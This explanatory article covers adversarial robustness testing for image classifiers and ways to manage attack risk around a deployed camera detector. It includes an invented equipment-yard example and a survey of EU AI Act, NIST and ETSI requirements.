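Most defences are supported only by tests in which known attacks failed, not by proof. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini showed how misleading such tests can be, using a defence that had appeared at a leading computer security conference. Its CIFAR-10 classifier was 92% accurate on unaltered pictures, but when Carlini ran the attack supplied with the defence's code, accuracy rose to 100% on the pictures tested.

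The attack made the model more accurate, which should have been a warning that the attack wasn't working. It followed the gradient in the direction that was supposed to increase the loss, but the defence had made the gradient point the wrong way. When Carlini reversed the direction by changing one character of the code, accuracy under attack fell to about 5%, which showed that the defence hadn't made the model any harder to fool.

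In an adaptive test, testers assume that the attacker knows the defence, and they design an attack for it. The right design depends on why the ordinary attack fails.

| Part of the defence | Why an ordinary attack fails | How the tester adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding, as in dithering | The gradient is zero almost everywhere | Apply the rounding, but ignore it when computing the gradient |
| Random resizing or noise | The gradient differs from run to run | Average the gradient over many runs |
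| A separate program that detects attacks | It flags the perturbed picture | Attack the model and the detector together |

In the last case, if $D$ is the detector's suspicion score, the tester looks for the perturbation that maximises

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - \lambda\,D(x+\delta)$$

and tries different values of $\lambda$, which sets how much weight the attack gives to avoiding detection.

Simple checks can expose a broken robustness test. Accuracy should not rise when the attack gets more steps or is allowed to change the image more. If the attack can change the image without limit, accuracy should fall to about zero, because the attacker can replace the picture entirely. Carlini estimates that an experienced tester needs about two days to find out whether a defence for image classifiers works, which is little time to spend on a defence that a product depends on.

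MeanSparse, the operation added to RobustBench's top ImageNet model, is a recent example. It replaces feature values close to their average with the average itself, which removes small variations and also disturbs the gradient. On CIFAR-10, adding it to the leading model raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.7% to 75.3%, but an attack adapted to the operation lowered the figure to 73.1%, slightly worse than the model without it. RobustBench records the same pattern on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where robust accuracy rose from 42.7% to 44.8% and then fell to 42.3% under the adapted attack. The ImageNet version's 2.5-point lead over an ordinary robust Swin-L may also disappear under an adapted attack.

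Adversarial training has held up much better under such tests, because it changes the weights and leaves the gradients usable. Even so, Carlini says progress on CIFAR-10 levelled off after 2020, despite more than 9,000 papers on adversarial examples.

### Fine-tuning and smaller devices

A developer who adapts a robust backbone can keep much of its robustness by continuing to train on attacked pictures. Singh and colleagues did this with their ConvNeXt-B on Flowers-102, a set of flower photographs. The model reached 84.0% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 54.8% under attacks of up to 8/255.

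Freezing the backbone can also preserve some robustness. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compared image encoders for assistants that answer questions about pictures. Assistants with adversarially trained encoders scored higher under attack than those with ordinary CLIP, but lower on unaltered pictures.

Ordinary fine-tuning is riskier because it optimizes only for accuracy on unaltered pictures and does nothing to keep the weights robust. Çağatan and colleagues found that after full fine-tuning, a backbone's earlier results hardly predicted its vulnerability to attacks on individual pictures. Their backbones had no adversarial training, so the evidence is indirect. Still, a developer who fine-tunes a robust backbone in the ordinary way should not advertise its original score.

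The same question applies to compressed models, but there is less evidence to answer it. To fit a model onto a phone or camera, developers store its weights with fewer digits, remove some of the weights, or train a smaller model to imitate it. Neither Singh's team nor Wang's reports results for compressed models, and the smallest model in Singh's comparison has 22 million parameters, six times as many as MobileNetV2. Tests can also easily overstate a compressed model's robustness, because rounding inside the model can make the gradient vanish. A standard attack may then fail even though a perturbation computed on the uncompressed version still works.

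### What to publish about a model's limits

A buyer can learn little from a single robustness score without knowing which attack was used to measure it. On the same 1,000 ImageNet pictures, Reznik and colleagues list a robust ResNet-101 at 46.5% accuracy under projected gradient descent with 100 steps and 42.2% under AutoAttack. A useful record names the attack, gives results at several perturbation budgets and includes attacks that the developer did not train for. Singh's results for one ConvNeXt-B include much of this information.

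| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Training | Attacks of up to 4/255, two steps |
| Test | AutoAttack on 5,000 ImageNet pictures, margin of error up to 1.4 points |
| Accuracy on unaltered pictures | 75.9% |
| Robust accuracy at 2, 4, 6 and 8 steps out of 255 | 66.9%, 56.1%, 43.8%, 30.4% |
| Robust accuracy when the sum of all changes is at most 75 | 23.3% |

A product developer would need to add to the record the accuracy of the same design with ordinary training, as Bunzel recommends, so that buyers can see how much accuracy was lost to gain robustness. The developer should also include results for patches and simple edits such as rotations and overlays, and state which of these have not been tested. If the product cleans its input or runs a patch detector, the developer should publish results for an attack designed against the whole system.

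Developers should measure all robustness figures on the version that customers receive, after fine-tuning and compression, using images like those it will process. They should also date the results, because a better attack can lower a published score even if the model hasn't changed.

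## What operators can do around the model, and what rules require

An operator who can't retrain a model can still limit the damage when it fails. In *The race to robustness*, Farlow and colleagues call for machine learning security to move away from a contest between attacks and defences. They want companies to choose controls according to risk, as they do in other areas of computer security, and researchers to agree on benchmarks for testing defences. They also point out that no model has to meet a standard benchmark before deployment.

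Raff, Benaroch and Farris also start from risk but reach a less alarming conclusion. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (final version 2025), they argue that most companies can manage the risk more cheaply by changing the system around a model than by making the model robust. The dispute is over whether a model's fragility is by itself a reason to act.

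### The case for leaving the model alone

The argument rests on the same trade-off as the break-even formula for adversarial training. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model handles attacked inputs as accurately as any others. If $A$ is the ordinary model's accuracy and $z$ the accuracy lost by making it robust, the two models cost the same when the share of inputs that are attacks is

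$$p = \frac{z}{z + k(A-z)}$$

As before, $k$ is the relative cost of an error under attack. If all errors cost the same, $k$ is 1 and the formula reduces to $p = z/A$. For a model with 95% accuracy and 1% of inputs under attack, a robust version is worth using only if it loses less than 0.95 points of accuracy. The robust ImageNet models that Bunzel studied lost 8.5 points on average. (The paper's own general equation lacks one factor of $z$, but its result for equal costs is correct.)

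Both assumptions favour the robust model, so more realistic ones would strengthen the case against it. Raff and colleagues also count the extra computation needed for training, which they put at 100 to more than 1,000 times the usual amount. That estimate is too high for today's image classifiers, which need only about four times the usual amount.

The result therefore depends mainly on how often attacks happen and how much they cost. Evasion attacks change an input to cause a wrong answer. Raff and colleagues consider them realistic when the attacker has limited access to the model. They consider white-box evasion impractical because an attacker who has obtained a company's model and data probably has easier ways to do harm.

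Operators can try to reduce the number of attacks by making users register before they submit inputs, adding hand-written rules to the model's decision, and retraining regularly so that old attacks stop working. They can also check a random sample of the model's answers by hand.

Raff and colleagues applied this reasoning to eight published cases. In one, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass face recognition at a Chinese tax office, and obtained $77 million with false invoices. Raff and colleagues argue that fingerprints, or a digital key issued in person, would have prevented much of this. In another case, researchers designed a printed sticker for a hat to defeat face recognition, but a guard who saw the sticker would know that the wearer was hiding something. A robust model was one of the few workable remedies for the antivirus product Cylance, because anyone could buy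 the product and reverse-engineer it.

Their advice is for organisations that offer attackers a large reward, supply models to others, or work in or for government. These organisations should list their models and the plausible attacks on each, make the models at highest risk more robust, and change the processes around them. Other companies can wait, but should keep robustness in their long-term plans, because attacking the model may become the easiest way to break in as their ordinary security improves.

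### Where the argument fails

The weakest part of this reasoning is the low rating for white-box attacks. If a company downloaded its model from a public site, an attacker can do the same without breaking into the company. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that pretrained ImageNet networks are easy to guess, but cite a study in which attackers with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time. Newer transfer attacks on commercial services have succeeded up to about 90% of the time.

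Cameras that run their own detector are exposed in the same way as Cylance's product, as Bill Swearingen showed with a Flock camera. By Raff and colleagues' criteria, these cameras need a robust model.

Their ratings of how often attacks happen rest on judgement, and the share of attacks, $p$, can change. If someone publishes an easy way to evade a camera, last year's figure for $p$ is no longer reliable.

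Checking random answers by hand puts an upper limit on $p$. If none of $n$ randomly chosen answers turns out to be an attack, the operator can be 95% confident that $p$ is below about $3/n$. For 1,000 answers the limit is 0.3%, which is useful for a service that receives a lot of spam but too loose to help much against a burglar who comes once a year.

The argument also depends on a person or a second sensor checking the model's output. Without that check, the system acts on the model's errors. The sticker on the hat gives its wearer away only if somebody looks at the hat. A car that must brake within a fraction of a second can't wait for a person, and an upload filter may handle too many pictures for people to see more than a few.

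### A camera at a site entrance

In an invented example, a camera watches the gate of a yard that stores building machinery. Nobody is on site at night. The camera runs a detector built on a public model and alerts a remote guard when it finds a person or vehicle.

The most likely attackers are thieves, perhaps with help from a former employee who knows the camera's make. They can choose their clothes, carry a printed board, cover a vehicle or change the wall behind the gate. They can't edit the camera's images unless they have broken into its network.

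Suppose the detector processes 100,000 video clips a year and two of them show disguised thieves. A successful theft costs $50,000, while an ordinary error is usually a false alarm that costs $5 of the guard's time. If every disguise works, the expected loss from theft is $100,000 a year.

Without figures for printed disguises, Bunzel's ImageNet averages can serve as estimates for a robust detector. An 8.5-point loss of accuracy would add about 8,500 errors a year, costing $42,500. A robust accuracy of 46.7% would prevent $46,700 of theft, so the robust model would be worth using, but its net benefit would be only $4,200.

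A sensor in the road that catches 95% of the thieves, whatever they wear, would reduce the expected loss to $5,000. The robust model would then prevent only about $2,300 of theft and still cost $42,500 in false alarms. Raff and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds for this yard only if it has the sensor.

A thief has to complete several steps, and the operator can interfere with most of them.

| What the thief has to do | What the operator can do |
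|---|---|
| Find out which detector the camera uses | Very little, if the model is public or the camera is on sale |
| Test a disguise | Hide the system's response and look for repeated visits |
| Pass the gate unnoticed | Add a second sensor and use many video frames |
| Load a machine before anyone looks | Send unexplained movement to a guard |
| Leave with the machine | Keep the gate locked when the system is in doubt |

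The thief may also ignore the detector and climb the fence or spray paint on the lens. An operator should deal with these easier methods first, since a robust detector won't stop either.

### A second sensor

A second sensor helps most when the attacker's change does not affect it. The published evidence for infrared is limited. In *Automating Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Kalin, Noever and colleagues (2021) trained separate MobileNetV2 classifiers on colour and infrared aerial pictures of vehicles. The infrared classifier was slightly less accurate on test pictures, at 73.6% compared with 76.4% for colour.

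They then computed six gradient attacks on one type of picture and tried them on the others. The infrared classifier resisted two one-step attacks computed on other types of picture. The other four attacks worked better, and the team left defences against them to future work.

In one respect, this test was harder on the detector than a real gate would be, because the attack program could edit the infrared pictures directly. A printed jacket changes a person's colours much more than their heat, so infrared may help more against printed patterns than the experiment suggests, but the team did not test printed patterns. The TNO experiments on vehicles showed that someone who can alter the camera's data can defeat an infrared detector too.

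A light beam across the gate or a metal detector in the road avoids image recognition altogether. The operator still has to decide how to combine its signal with the camera's. Suppose that a disguise defeats the camera 60% of the time, the beam fails 5% of the time, and the failures are independent. If either device can raise the alarm, the system misses

$$0.60 \times 0.05 = 3\%$$

of disguised thieves. If both must agree, it misses

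$$1 - 0.40 \times 0.95 = 62\%$$

Requiring the camera and the sensor to agree before raising an alarm reduces false alarms from foxes and rain, but makes the system slightly easier to evade than the camera alone. Raising an alarm when either one detects something is more secure, but the guard spends more time checking alarms, and the operator also has to pay for the sensor.

### Agreement across video frames

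Many systems raise an alarm only after a detector finds something in several frames. The number of frames required also affects how easily a disguise prevents an alarm. Suppose a disguised thief is in view at ten moments, far enough apart to count as independent. The disguise has a 90% chance of hiding the thief at each moment, while an empty scene has a 1% chance of causing a false detection at any given moment.

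| Detections needed in ten moments | Chance of catching the thief | Chance of a false alarm in an empty scene |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 9.6% |
| 2 | 26% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 7% | 0.01% |

Testing only with undisguised people would not reveal this weakness. The detector finds such a person at 90% of moments, so the alarm would sound almost every time under all three rules, and the installer would see no reason to avoid requiring three detections.

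Evtimov's team found that real disguises fail intermittently. Using more frames needs no new hardware, but requiring fewer detections to trigger an alarm produces many more alarms. An operator can partly avoid this by requiring several detections for an automatic siren and only one for a quiet alert to the guard.

### Human review of doubtful cases

People can recognise many pictures that fool a model, as the ETH Zurich test showed. An operator can use this ability by setting two confidence thresholds. In the yard, a detection above 75% might raise an alarm, and one between 20% and 75% might go to the guard to check. A disguise would then have to push the confidence below 20%, which is harder than pushing it below 75%.

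A detector that misses a thief completely produces no doubtful case for the guard to review. The system should therefore also send the guard clips in which something moved or broke the beam but the detector found nothing. Reviewing 200 such clips a night, at ten seconds each, would take about 33 minutes.

A thief could also exploit that workload by shaking a tree or releasing balloons for several nights until the guard stops looking carefully. The operator can test for this by occasionally having a colleague walk through the gate and recording how often the guard responds.

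### Query limits

Query limits suit services that accept uploaded pictures. An operator can require an account, cap the number of submissions and return only a label. These measures are inexpensive and make older attacks that need thousands of queries much harder, but they don't stop a determined attacker, since some label-only attacks need very few queries. They also inconvenience legitimate customers who send large batches.

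The yard's camera has no upload page, but a thief can still test a disguise by walking past in it and waiting to see whether anyone comes. A siren or light that turns on at each detection immediately shows the thief whether the disguise worked. A silent alert delays that feedback until a guard arrives, but it doesn't help if the thief has bought the same camera and tests disguises at home.

### Logs and drift alarms

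Logs help an operator find out what happened in an attack and test a replacement model, though they rarely stop the attack itself. A useful log includes the video, the detector's confidence scores, the model version and signals from the other sensors. Video at 2 megabits per second takes about 650 gigabytes for 30 days. It also shows identifiable people, so the operator needs to set a deletion date and strictly control who can watch it.

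A drift alarm warns the operator when a model's results change over time. Suppose the road sensor counts 400 vehicles a day and the camera normally misses four of them (1%). An alarm set at more than ten misses a day would go off by chance about once a year. It would soon reveal a dirty lens, a bad software update or a disguise that many drivers had started to use.

One thief would raise the day's count of disagreements between the camera and the road sensor from four to five, and nobody would notice. To catch rare attacks, the operator should review each disagreement instead of waiting for the total to rise. In this example, that takes about four checks a day.

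### Fallback and replacement

A fallback mode determines what happens when the camera fails or its results become doubtful. The yard's gate could stay locked until the guard has looked at the video. If it opened instead, a thief could get in by causing a fault, for instance by covering the lens. A locked gate delays legitimate drivers at night, and people inside must still be able to leave in an emergency.

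The operator also needs a plan for replacing a model that proves weak. The plan must state which public model the product uses, who can change it, and how the system will run in the meantime. An operator who doesn't know which model the product uses can't tell whether a newly reported attack affects the system.

Raff and colleagues suggest that retraining every three months would limit how long an attack remains useful, but this depends on what the developer retrains. Pulfer and colleagues' tests suggest that replacing only the last layer every quarter would achieve very little, while fine-tuning the whole model would stop most attacks computed on the public backbone. Switching to a different backbone is probably more effective, but the developer has to test the new one first, and keeping a tested spare ready costs money.

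### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, names adversarial examples as a problem. It covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These systems must have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The party that puts a system on the market, which the Act calls the provider, must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use.

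The EU AI Act deals with ordinary faults and attacks in separate paragraphs. The first requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the means may include backup or fail-safe plans. The second, on cybersecurity, requires measures where appropriate against attacks, including inputs designed to cause mistakes and tampering with training data or pretrained components. The Act therefore treats resistance to attack, which researchers usually call robustness, mostly as a matter of cybersecurity. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), identify shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect their terms with those of machine-learning research.

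These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them as follows.

| Type of high-risk system | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometrics | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The requirements for Annex III systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, they were delayed partly to give companies access to the technical standards first. Systems already on the market when the requirements start to apply are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

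The yard's camera may not be high-risk. It detects people but does not identify them, so it is probably not one of the biometric systems the Act lists. Annex III also includes critical infrastructure, as itcko's *EU AI Omnibus* notes, so the same camera might count as a safety component at an electricity substation. The amended definition of a safety component, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, covers components that are intended to reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. A camera that keeps people away from high-voltage equipment fits this definition better than one that guards a parked digger.

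A high-risk camera connected to a network may also be able to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, which include those on adversarial examples, through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital parts. Under the 2026 amendments, a high-risk system that falls under that law and meets the relevant conditions counts as meeting those requirements.

### NIST and the British and European standards

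NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the American taxonomy of attacks, is guidance and places no duties on anyone. It defines types of attack and describes possible defences and their limits. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues intend its shared terms to inform later standards and practical guides. NIST planned to update the document every year, according to its announcement on an Auburn University mailing list, but the March 2025 edition was still the one in the OECD's policy database in May 2026.

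The taxonomy is most useful to an operator as a checklist. The yard's owner can use it as a reminder to ask about stolen models and poisoned training data as well as disguises, but it doesn't specify how many disguised thieves the camera should catch.

The European standards organisation ETSI published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223) in 2025. The standard builds on the British government's code of practice for AI cybersecurity and on guidelines from British and American security agencies, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. A company that follows the British code has therefore already done much of the preparation for the European standard.

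EN 304 223 has 13 principles covering design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life, according to Cyber Compliance Watch's *ETSI EN 304 223*. An earlier version from April 2025 also had 13. They included assessing threats, tracking assets and making people responsible for the system, according to UKAuthority's *ETSI publishes principles for cyber security of AI*. These principles match several of the yard's controls, such as the record of which model the camera uses.

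*A world first* (ETSI, 2026) describes ETSI's standard as setting minimum security requirements for everyone in the AI supply chain. The standard's principles cover what organisations do, and none of the published summaries mentions a test score. Following the standard does not automatically satisfy the AI Act, whose own supporting standards are late.

### Is there a minimum robustness score?

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness but sets no minimum score. It requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. NIST's taxonomy has no minimum score either, and nothing published about EN 304 223 suggests that it has one. Models can therefore still enter use without meeting an agreed benchmark, as Farlow and colleagues complained in 2023.

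Requiring all vision models to meet a single robustness score would be a poor solution. If a law required 60% robust accuracy against pixel changes of up to 4/255, only a few of the best published ImageNet models would pass. Their scores would be almost no guide to security at the yard, where thieves wear printed patterns and can't edit pixels. Operators would also get no credit for the road sensor, which did more to protect the yard than a robust model could.

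A test of the whole system would be more useful. A standard for entry cameras could require an alarm in at least 95 of 100 trials with people wearing a published set of disguises. The developer could pass by hardening the detector, adding a sensor or using a guard. A system with a true alarm rate of 95% would often score a few points higher or lower by chance. The result also would not cover disguises invented after the test, so regulators would have to update the set regularly and keep some disguises secret.

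### Who answers for an inherited weakness?

In the EU, the provider of a high-risk system is responsible for meeting Article 15, even if a weakness comes from a model it downloaded, such as a backbone that a camera company uses but didn't train.

How much help the camera company can demand from the model's publisher depends on the licence. The amended Act requires a provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers are exempt for tools and components that they publish under a free and open-source licence, unless these are general-purpose AI models. The publisher of a small open-source classifier such as MobileNetV2 would probably not have to help the company under this rule. Whether the exemption covers large models such as CLIP may depend on whether they count as general-purpose, which the amendment does not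 settle.

Under a different rule, a company that turns somebody else's finished AI system into a high-risk one becomes its new provider. The original provider must tell the new one about known limitations and failure modes and give it access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Companies that break either rule can face fines.

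| Party | Role at a high-risk site | Main responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher of an open-source classifier | Supplies the backbone | Usually no duty to help the camera company under the supplier rule |
| Developer of the camera system | Acts as provider | Meet Article 15 and monitor the system after sale |
| Site owner | Operates the system | Follow the instructions and monitor its performance |

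Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that providers must still have a plan for monitoring their systems after sale, with guidance from the Commission due by 2 September 2027. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 15 accuracy robustness cybersecurity deployer guide* says that the operator must use the system within the conditions the provider declared and check that it performs as promised. If the instructions require a working road sensor and the owner disconnects it to avoid false alarms, the provider has a good argument that the resulting theft was not its fault.

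If the system is not high-risk, as is probably true of the yard's, the owner cannot rely on these rules and depends more on the purchase contract. The owner should ask which public model the camera uses, how much of it the developer retrained, and which attacks the developer tested on the finished product. The contract should also state how soon the developer must report a newly discovered weakness and who pays for the replacement. An owner who downloads a model and builds the system without a supplier must also do the developer's testing.
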